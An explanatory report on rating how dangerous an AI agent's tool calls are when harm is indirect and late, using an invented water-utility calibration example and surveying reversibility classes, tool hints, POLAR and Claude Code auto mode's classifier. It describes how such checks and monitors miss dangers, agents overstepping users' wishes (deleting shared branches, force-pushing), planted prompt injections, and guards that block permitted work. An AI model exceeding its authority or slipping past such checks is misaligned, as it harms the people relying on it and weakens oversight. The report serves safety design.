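# Judging how dangerous an AI agent's action is when the harm is indirect and late

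## Why indirect and late harm is hard to rate in advance

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can edit a record, run a program, send an email or issue an instruction to staff. Some actions do harm immediately, such as deleting the wrong folder. Others do harm weeks later, after other software and people have acted on what the agent changed. Anyone who lets an agent work unattended needs some estimate of the danger before each action runs, which is much harder to make when the harm is late.

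### Agents, tool calls and permission systems

A tool call is a request from an agent to an outside program. The agent names the tool and fills in the details, the program carries out the request and returns a short result, and the agent uses the result to choose its next step. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

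Much of the evidence on dangerous actions also comes from coding, where the harm tends to be quick. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is a set of tasks on which coding agents do damage while completing the work. Of its cases, 51.3% involve deleting, wiping or truncating something, and 58.0% involve targets outside the task (one case can count under both). A check can often detect this sort of damage in the command itself, or in the file system a moment later.

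A permission system is the set of rules, programs and people that allow a tool call, block it or send it to someone for approval. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode leaves most approvals to software. It automatically allows tools that can only read. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets people review the changes. A second AI model judges most other actions.

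### Criticality, misses and false alarms

Criticality is how much care an action needs before it runs. It depends on how bad the harm would be (severity), how likely the harm is, whether anyone can restore the earlier state and how much effort or money that would take (reversibility), and how many people or systems the action reaches. Industries with long experience of accidents routinely score some of these factors. The drinking-water specification from Water UK (2018), the water companies' trade body, calls for scoring each hazard on likelihood and consequence, both before and after accounting for safeguards, to show the remaining risk.

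*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, divides an action's danger more finely, into six factors: how harmful its direct result is, how many people or things it directly touches, how vulnerable they are, how many other systems or people depend on the thing changed, whether anyone can intercept the action, and whether it can be reversed. Dependency is the most relevant factor for indirect harm, because an edit to a single record directly touches one thing, but half an organisation may rely on that record.

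Shang and colleagues changed these properties one at a time in recorded agent runs and asked 20 models for the next action. When they removed the review step before execution, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. The models were not careful enough to make up for the missing review. The test evaluates only that next action, so it is of little use for assessing harm that arrives weeks later.

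Any check on actions has a miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through (the false-negative rate), and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks (the false-positive rate). Lowering one usually raises the other. Auto mode's quick first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff's agents, and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones. A slower second look at the actions the filter had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4%, or from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless calls, but raised misses to 17%.

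Anthropic took the 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This method is sensible, but it captures only danger that somebody recognised. An action that causes damage two months later in another department would probably be counted as harmless, and a check that let it through would be scored as correct.

### An example from a water utility

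In this invented example, a water utility gives an agent access to its maintenance software and asks it to reduce a backlog of overdue jobs. Among other changes, the agent extends the calibration interval of a chlorine analyser from 30 days to 90.

The analyser continuously measures how much chlorine remains in the treated water. Its readings drift, so technicians calibrate it from time to time. A dosing controller uses the reading to decide how much chlorine to add. The Government of Ontario's *Residual chlorine analyzers technical bulletin* (2012) describes this arrangement at stations that top up chlorine along the network. The maintenance software is of an ordinary kind, which the International Water Association (IWA, 2025) defines as software for managing assets, work orders, inventory and schedules.

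| Time after the edit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Technicians have just calibrated the analyser. The agent changes the interval, and the scheduling software cancels the work orders for days 30 and 60. |
| Days 1 to 60 | Technicians follow the new schedule and do other jobs. The analyser starts to read slightly too high, and the controller trims the dose, still within a safe margin. |
| From about week nine | The error has grown so large that the controller adds too little chlorine. Bacteria and viruses can survive in the water, and customers may fall ill. |
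| Day 90 | The next calibration falls due. |

Nothing breaks, and the displayed reading stays on target because the controller holds it there, so a low-chlorine alarm on the same analyser never sounds. Water Online's *Every Bad Chlorine Reading Costs You Twice* (2026) describes human operators making the same error when readings that are too high lead them to cut the dose too early.

The example assumes that the utility has no routine check of analyser readings against hand-taken samples, or neglects it. In the United States, *Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009), the Environmental Protection Agency's procedure for these analysers, requires such a check at least every seven days. The two values must agree within 0.1 mg/L or 15%, whichever is larger. A utility that did this properly would probably find the drift well before week nine.

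An interval of 90 days would not seem unusual. For one common type of analyser, EPA's *Drinking Water Instrumentation Data Integrity Checklists* (2022) recommend new electrolyte every three to six months and a new membrane cap once a year. Longer maintenance intervals contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that worn threads in a tail mechanism caused the crash. The airline had lengthened the intervals for lubricating the part and checking its wear, and the regulator had approved both changes.

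Water utilities already use agents, though for different tasks from the one in the example. The American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of employees at DC Water, Washington's utility, use AI tools, including agents, for repetitive administrative or summary work. It describes uses such as contact lists, legal summaries and board reports, none of them close to water treatment. But a maintenance schedule is also administrative work, and in the example that kind of work is enough to lead to harm.

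### What lies between the action and the harm

Three things separate the agent's edit from the under-chlorinated water, and each keeps something from whoever must decide whether to allow the edit.

Downstream systems are software or equipment that act on what the agent changed, without the agent calling them. In the example, these are the scheduling software and the dosing controller. The agent's tool call confirms that the record is saved, but neither the agent nor the permission system receives a list of everything that reads the record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tools by whether someone can undo their effects, and it lists hidden downstream automation among the things its tests provide no evidence about.

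Such a system can turn one wrong number into a physical event, as happened at a Scottish reservoir in October 2018. *Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose*, by Scotland's drinking-water regulator, DWQR, describes how a scaling error sent the dosing control a reading of 0 mg/l when the chlorine cell was correctly measuring 0.7 mg/l. As designed, the control responded by running the pumps at their 90% limit. The overdose lasted about 18 hours, and the utility calculated that chlorine concentrations may have reached 3.5 mg/l. The error ran in the opposite direction from the one in the invented example, but the mechanism was the same.

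A human executor is a person who carries out an instruction, schedule or recommendation that an agent produced. It is uncertain whether that person would notice a mistake. Technicians may not catch a wrongly cancelled job, because it does not appear on their list of today's jobs. Even someone standing next to the equipment can miss a problem. At Glassford, an operator came to the site on the first day, found that the signal had been lost and asked for further alarms to be suppressed. DWQR concluded that the operator did not understand what the lost signal would do and had not noticed the pump speeding up. However, staff on a planned visit the next day discovered the overdose.

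When harm is delayed, there is nothing wrong to observe on the day of the edit, and any test that day would pass. The harm may also depend on a later event whose timing nobody can predict. At Strathyre, another Scottish treatment works, staff left the chlorine dosing on manual after fixing a fault in February 2023. This did no damage for a few days. Then, DWQR found, the water's demand for chlorine suddenly rose and the dosing could not respond.

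Of the parts of criticality, likelihood suffers most from all this, because it becomes a product of several probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

P(harm) = P(software cancels the jobs) × P(technicians follow the schedule) × P(drift becomes dangerous) × P(no other check catches it)

With made-up values of 1, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is just under 3%. If the other checks happen not to be working, the last factor is 1 and the result is about 29%, even though the agent's edit is the same.

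Safeguards sometimes fail together. DWQR's *Alligin WTW Loss of disinfection* describes a Scottish water treatment works where a chlorine pump ran without delivering any chlorine in August 2024. The site had seven safeguards relevant to the fault, and six did not work effectively. Those six included two automatic shutdown levels that staff had lowered to 0.01 and 0.05 mg/l during earlier maintenance and never reset. This was another small change with a delayed effect, though here people made it.

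### The recovery window

Anyone with access to the maintenance software can change the 90 back to 30 in a second at any time. The edit is among the safest actions an agent can take if it is judged only by whether someone can undo it. Auto mode allows edits inside a project for similar reasons, which makes sense for source code that nobody has run or released yet.

What the question leaves out is time. The recovery window is the period after an action during which undoing it still prevents the harm. In the example it is about nine weeks. The undo helps only if

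time to detect the error + time to repair it < recovery window

Repair can take more than reversing the edit. On day 1, reversing it takes a second and is enough, because the analyser is still accurate. On day 50, putting the old number back leaves the analyser as wrong as before, and a technician has to visit to calibrate it. If that visit takes three days to arrange, somebody must notice the error by about day 60. In the example, nobody has a reason to look before the calibration on day 90, almost four weeks after the window has closed. The undo button still works on day 90, but by then the utility can only offer compensation, meaning a further action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as paying customers who fell ill.

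Both terms on the left are hard to know in advance, and detection is easy to underestimate. At Alligin the dosing failed at 14:27 and an alarm reached the control centre at 15:09, but staff assumed that the site was preparing to shut down and suppressed the alarm. They first called an operator at 21:11, almost seven hours after the failure, even though the alarm had worked and a control centre was monitoring the plant. That operator had reached the legal limit on working hours, and the next one had a two-hour journey. Chlorine was back to normal by 23:52, nearly nine and a half hours after the failure. The plant stood idle for about three of those hours. Samples showed no water quality failures, so the total seems to have fitted inside the window.

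### Six approaches and three disagreements

Rating actions by type means giving each tool a fixed class in advance, often based on whether someone can undo its effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has simple hints of this kind and treats a tool without them as potentially destructive. A second model can instead judge each action in its context, as in auto mode. Forecasting uses a model to predict an action's consequences before it runs, to catch steps that *DreamGuard* (2026) describes as looking benign locally but contributing to a hazardous outcome. In HAZOP, the hazard and operability study of the process industries, a team applies fixed guide words such as "more" or "late" to each part of a process to find harmful deviations. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for finding control actions that are unsafe in their context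 even when nothing has broken, which describes the analyser case fairly well. Limiting actions relies less on rating them than on keeping a gap between decision and effect, which *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes as a way to ensure that unsafe decisions can still be checked, delayed or blocked.

Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether a model can forecast late harm or learn to recognise it from experience. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that safety predictions got substantially worse over horizons of at most six actions. Supporters also disagree about whether a person in the chain makes an action safer, since a technician may question a bad schedule or simply follow it. They disagree, too, about whether the danger is visible in the action itself. Anthropic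 judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample irreversible, but it rated each call in isolation, and a change from 30 to 90 would probably not have been judged irreversible.

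## Rating actions by type and by whether they can be undone

The easiest way to judge an agent's actions is to classify its tools before it starts. Someone lists the tools and gives each one a fixed class, so the permission system only has to look up the class when the agent calls a tool.

There is a strong case for rating actions from a list. Looking up a rating takes almost no computation, and writing the list takes little work. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, declared only three things for each tool in their test environment: which of four kinds of effect it has, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and which resources it reads and writes. With these declarations, software could replay a recorded run and pick out every deletion or email that the user had not confirmed. It found 94 in one small model's test runs, without a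 second model or a human judge. People can also read such a list before the agent runs, argue over it and correct it. After an accident, they can find the entry that let the action through.

When an action's class is looked up in a fixed list, the agent's reasoning cannot change it at run time. An agent may conclude that a deletion is harmless, perhaps because it has read a web page with a false instruction planted in it, and a second model that reads the agent's reasoning could accept the same conclusion. The lookup still returns the same class, provided that the agent cannot change the list or bypass the software that reads it.

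Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that an agent perform low-risk, reversible actions alone, perform medium-risk ones while an operator is notified, and wait for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. A gateway enforces these tiers before the agent can act.

### Tool hints and published tiers

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol. A program called a server offers the tools, and the server's author can attach four yes-or-no hints to each one. The protocol defines the hints as follows.

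| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the author leaves it blank |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does and a memory tool does not | True |

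These defaults assume the worst about any tool whose author fills in nothing.

Authors can be careless or dishonest, however, and under the protocol, applications should never base decisions about tools on hints from a server they do not trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the Model Context Protocol, asked during the review of the original proposal how an application could use a flag it cannot trust. The specification leaves each application to decide how much weight to give a hint. Trust is less of a problem inside an organisation that runs its own servers.

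Few tools carry a useful warning. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools on public servers. The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of them, but it means nothing on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value for the hint, and only 3.1% had one that marked them as destructive. Even a complete and accurate set of hints would leave out how to reverse a call, how much effort or money that takes, and how long it remains possible.

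*Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guide to AI agents, sorts whole systems into low, moderate and high risk. One mark of a low-risk system is that its actions are easy to reverse. A system is high-risk if it can take actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. The guide also lists kinds of action that need human approval: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to a system of record (a database that the organisation treats as authoritative). The list is blunt, but anyone can apply it without knowing much about the particular tool.

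### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi, whose study appeared in November 2026, proposed a finer scale with five classes.

| Class | Name | What it covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state, and nobody outside has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
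| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The line between R1 and R2 is the line between restoring and compensating. Exact restoration has three requirements:

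- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first requirement but not the other two. A backup cannot undo a disclosure, because people remember what they have read.

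An unknown tool counts as R4 unless trusted hints cover it. A tool that can do several things takes the class of its most serious effect, but further rules can lower the class for particular inputs. Waghmare and Sufi want such rules to describe a narrow safe form rather than check that an obviously dangerous word is missing. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that does more than read.

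They then built a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers, using AI assistance to draft and audit it. In the registry, 62% of the tools are in R0, 21% are in R4, and the remaining 88 are in the three middle classes. They could translate the native hints into classes for 481 of the tools, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of those, or about a quarter. If approval were required from R2 up, following the hints would let 20 tools run without the approval they need under the registry, and would stop 41 tools that the registry allows to run without approval. Some disagreement is unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into R2.

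Neither rating is a ground truth, so Sufi, who co-wrote the study, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The 51% match rate is not a measure of accuracy, because a mismatch could be an error in the registry, an error in the review, or a sign that the definitions are unclear. For 139 of the tools, Sufi only approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed, and there was no independent second reviewer.

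Mismatches were much more common in R1 than in R0 or R4. The review agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 tools in R0 (pure reading) and 30 of 34 in R4 (permanent destruction). Of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable (R1), the review left one in that class and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Pure reading and permanent destruction seem fairly easy to recognise from the type of tool. Whether an edit is restorable, however, depends on who has used the result in the meantime, and raters can easily make different assumptions about that. The R1 rating also matters most for an unattended agent, because R1 is the only class in which the agent may change something first and report it afterwards.

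### What an undo does to later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the undos on small files and databases made for the purpose. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else sometimes edited it afterwards, and then the undo was run. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text every time, but it also erased any later edit, even one in a different paragraph.

More careful methods did better. One did not restore the file if anything had changed since the agent's edit, which protected the later work but left the mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit when the later change was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

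In Git, a version-control system, the undo could remove the wrong commit (a saved set of changes). The tested command steps back by one commit, so if a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk. In another test, undoing a commit made during an unfinished merge erased Git's record that a merge was under way. The registry had rated this tool R1.

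The SQLite test is perhaps the most instructive. The agent created a table in this small database, somebody added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. A test that compared the database before the agent acted and after the undo would still have passed, because the two states were identical.

The same tool can need different ratings in different environments. Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text from a plain text box after someone closed the tab, while Safari could not. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor.

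Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undos fail in ordinary use. They show that an undo that works perfectly on the day of the action can do damage if it is run a week later, even when the tool hasn't changed.

### From planning to POLAR

Rating actions by reversibility is older than language models. In classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, an action is reversible if some further sequence restores the earlier state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers turned this yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. Planning researchers separated stronger from weaker forms. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to estimate how well they could reset their surroundings. Grinsztajn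 and colleagues (2021) learned reversibility from the order of events. If two events only ever occur in one order, the change from the first to the second probably can't be undone.

Classical planning normally assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything. This is reasonable for a puzzle, but it fails when a colleague edits the same file or a chlorine analyser drifts on its own.

POLAR, which appeared in October 2026, applies the planning idea to tool calls. For each tool that changes something, a human curator records how it relates to actions that might undo it. These relations fall into five tiers, each with its own score. In the scores, w is the curator's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and the loss, which is at least 0 and less than 1, represents a cost such as a cancellation fee.

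| Tier | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool makes up for the action at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as a sent email | 0 |

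Before a call runs, POLAR searches backwards. It starts from the last of the proposed calls, looks up an undo for each, and checks any conditions against the current state of the database. It then joins the undos into an inverse sequence, which is a candidate plan for getting back. The sequence scores only as well as its weakest step:

score = minimum of the scores of all its steps

POLAR vetoes the call if the search finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

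Suppose an agent wants to change a customer's flight. The curator has recorded that a second rebooking makes up for the change, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 for the difference in fare. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so POLAR vetoes the call. At the same confidence, the call would pass only if the loss were about 0.11 or less. Adding another action with a perfect undo would not help, because the minimum score would still be 0.72.

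For each veto, the score gives a reason that a person can check, without any call to a language model at the moment of decision. It is not a probability, and losses do not accumulate across steps, so ten undo steps at 0.81 pass just as one does. Kang and colleagues state that the inverse sequence is a hypothesis. POLAR does not execute it or simulate the complete state after the action.

The POLAR tests used six models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models that did best on those tasks without POLAR scored lower with it. Their rewards fell further in retail, where one dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

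Reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so even gains in reward do not show that POLAR prevented harm. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which a customer may be entitled to request. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the miss rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

It is also unclear whether the backward search helped. In one variant, Kang and colleagues allowed only T1 relations, which the airline does not have, so POLAR refused almost every change to a booking. The gain for the model tested was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. Weak agents may do better on these tasks when something stops them from changing bookings.

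### Rating the calibration edit

In the water utility example, the agent changes an analyser's calibration interval from 30 days to 90, and the water may become unsafe from about week nine. The edit's rating depends on how the tool's author fills in the hints, although the danger to the water is the same in every case. The tool is not read-only, and it works on one closed database. It overwrites a number, so strictly speaking it does more than add. But an author who knows that the software keeps the old values might well mark it as non-destructive, which makes the edit R1 under Waghmare and Sufi's translation. If the author marks the tool as destructive, the edit becomes R3, and if the author leaves every hint blank, it becomes R4.

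Applying the classes directly works better, but only if the rater is well informed. The old interval is on record and the agent can write it back. A rater can less easily tell from the tool's name and description whether anybody outside the agent's control will act on the new interval. A rater who sees only the name and description would probably choose R1, and the agent would make the change and send a notice. A rater who knows that the scheduling software will cancel two calibrations, and that a dosing controller depends on the analyser, would choose R3, which covers physical changes.

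A curator would naturally enter the tool in POLAR as T2, because it can reverse its own effect. A careful curator could also write an approximate recovery window into the condition, for example by requiring that the last calibration was less than 30 days ago. POLAR would still approve the action on day 0, because technicians have just calibrated the analyser, so the condition holds and the score is close to 1. The search checks whether an undo would work at that time, before anyone has a reason to undo the action.

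Kovalenko and Redchych classify actions by consequence instead of mechanism. They count sending an email as destructive, although it only adds a message to the mailbox, because nobody can take back what the recipients have read. This is the right principle for late harm, but applying it requires knowing the consequence. They count moving a calendar event as an ordinary, correctable write, and to most people changing a calibration interval would look much like that.

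The table gives a plausible rating of the edit under each scheme.

| Scheme | Nobody has declared the downstream effect | Somebody has declared it |
|---|---|---|
| Kovalenko and Redchych | Write: read the current value first | Destructive: wait for confirmation |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R1: act, then notify | R3: ask |
| Kang and colleagues | T2, score close to 1: approve | T5, score 0: veto |
| AWS | Low-risk and reversible: act alone | High-risk: wait for approval |

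Stanford's list is an exception because it requires approval for edits to systems of record, and the maintenance software is presumably one. The edit would need approval whether or not anyone knew about the dosing controller, and so would every other change the agent made to the backlog.

Trofimov and Novikov call this kind of undo a "phantom compensation". Software reverses an effect, but an outsider's reaction to it remains, as when a supplier has already acted on an offer that the sender then withdraws. Restoring the 30-day interval on day 70 has the same limit, because under-chlorinated water has already left the plant.

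### Overrides, cautious defaults and their cost in approvals

Supporters of fixed ratings can reasonably reply that the declaration was incomplete and should be completed. Waghmare and Sufi let each organisation override a class if it records a reason. The utility could raise interval changes to R3 for every instrument that feeds a controller and leave them at R1 for the rest. Its engineers surely know which instruments those are. The rule would then apply to every later call, however convincing the agent's reasons for the change.

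Overrides can also lower a class, for instance where the organisation saves a copy before each edit. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. A saved copy of one file never justifies a lower class for automation that the edit triggers, but the classifier relies on people to declare such automation and does not search for it.

*Atomix* (2026), a system for running agents' tool calls as transactions, shows what can happen when a tool's effects are declared wrongly. With correct declarations, no irreversible effect escaped the system's control in 200 trials. When the declarations put effects in the wrong class, 17 escaped, and when they left out how to compensate for an action, 35 did. Declaring that a tool touches more than it does caused no escapes.

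This is an argument for assuming the worst, which would mean asking for more human approvals. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many more the Model Context Protocol might need. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 popular open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application's default settings let the tool run with no enforced human approval. The hints made little difference, since marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 applications and developer kits examined.

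If every application instead asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, the share without approval would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that a simple filter wrongly flags as destructive, the share of tool-application pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count pairs, not calls, so how many prompts a real user sees depends on which tools the agent uses and how often.

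Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approval prompts each task would involve. They counted where different rules would have paused for approval in 2,158 recorded runs from two sets of agent tests. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Their main version combined the classes with a guard that becomes stricter about sending data out once the agent has read some. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have triggered 1,904 prompts, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. A much cruder rule, which separates only reading from writing, would have triggered 1,895 prompts.

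It is unclear how much the five classes improve on the cruder rule of asking before every write. The analysts could identify the harmful action in 29 runs with a successful attack. The classes with the guard would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, and the cruder rule before 18. All 11 extra pauses came from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted retrieval as ordinary reading, their classes also caught 18, with 1,891 requests for approval in the harmless runs. On this evidence, the five classes do about as well as the cruder rule. Nobody reran the agents, so the replay cannot show what they would have done after a refusal. The attacks also did their harm quickly, so the result is weak evidence about harm that takes nine weeks.

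Waghmare and Sufi simulated an override that lowered the class of additions to private files with a saved copy, and it removed only one of the 1,904 requests. It might remove more requests in other deployments, since few actions in these tests met its conditions.

The rule that unknown tools count as irreversible does not help with the calibration edit. The tool is well known and has a rating, but the rater does not know about the dosing controller. A cautious default would catch the edit only if it covered every change to the maintenance records. Suppose that clearing the backlog takes 300 changes, ten of which concern instruments that feed a controller. The broad default then produces 300 requests, nearly all for harmless changes, and a supervisor who has approved the first 200 will probably also approve a 90-day interval. The narrow override produces ten requests, few enough for somebody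 to read properly. But the utility can write that override only after working out which records affect a controller, and the tool's description does not include that information.

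## Letting a second model judge each action in context

A table that rates tools gives every call to a tool the same rating, even when the danger varies from one call to the next. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) is routine if the agent created it an hour ago, but serious if it holds a colleague's unfinished work. A command that does little damage to a test database does a lot of damage to the one customers are using. A refund may be fine while the agent has authority to give it, but forbidden once a manager withdraws that authority.

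Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios for *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each scenario places one operation, with the same amount and recipient, in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. Any rule that always gives the same answer for the same operation therefore gets half of the cases wrong. Two of the eight set-ups they tried on 160 of these cases made no mistakes. One was Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, and the other was GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model built to apply written policies. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

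A good second model can judge an action in context, which no table can do, at least when the model is given the policy and the evidence, as it was by Jing and colleagues. Adding more judges does not clearly help. On a further set of 1,215 access requests, running Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 requests that the policy permitted.

Developers also write rules that a fixed pattern can't check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. An automated count matched 16.6% of the rules to a built-in control, and human labels suggested the true share was lower. The rule "Never commit secrets", for instance, depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

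### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode in Claude Code is a widely used system of this kind, and Anthropic has described it in detail. Each action goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that allow an action, refuse it or require a question to the user. It suspends rules broad enough to allow any code at all, such as one that permits every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the second model.
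2. It allows tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, apart from some protected files.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier first answers with a single yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If that quick filter flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.
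5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The two stages save time and money, since most actions pass the quick filter and need no reasoning.

The classifier works from rules written in ordinary language. The original set listed more than twenty things to block, including destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent did not create. The classifier checks these first, then a list of exceptions, then whether the user asked for the action. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this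 because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, which might mislead the classifier. For example, the agent might claim that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it. Claude Code also removes tool outputs because an attacker can plant text in them.

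Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the explanations and outputs made it worse at catching dangerous actions. It had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

This design shows the classifier what the agent is about to do, but little of what the agent has found out about the thing it is changing. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up.

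In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what a judge misses when it reads only text. Their example is a common command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. It deletes only the build folder in one project, but in another project with different build instructions it deletes the source code and its history. They made 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that also destroys a protected file, and paired each task with a version in which the tool is harmless.

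Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. The test used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so it did not quite match the product that Anthropic ships. The comparison is also loose, because the run without approval used different surrounding software. But Wu and colleagues say such judges fail "for lack of visibility, not for lack of strictness", and that explanation would apply to any model that reads the same text.

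Their remedy, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed and gives the judge a short report before the change becomes permanent. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. This is a large improvement for immediate damage. Caper would help much less with the water utility's calibration edit, even if it were extended beyond shell commands, because a trial run would show only one number changing from 30 to 90.

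### Misses, false alarms and consent

In tests that Anthropic reported in March 2026, the reasoning stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%, because it released some dangerous actions that the quick filter had stopped. The 17% is about nine of 52 dangerous actions, all "overeager" ones in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

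In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

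This is good news, but only about recognising a certain kind of danger. Somebody had already noticed each of the 52 actions, so the danger was probably fairly easy to see in the command. Anthropic also distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, in which the agent misunderstands how far an action reaches and, for example, mistakes a shared resource for a test one. The classifier is supposed to catch both, but the 52 actions test only whether it catches overeager ones. The calibration edit is an honest mistake, because the agent doesn't know that a chlorine controller depends on the record.

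### Changes from August to October 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the decision. An October 22 update extended the default to most of Anthropic's other apps on those plans. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan when people use it interactively, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, normally judges the actions.

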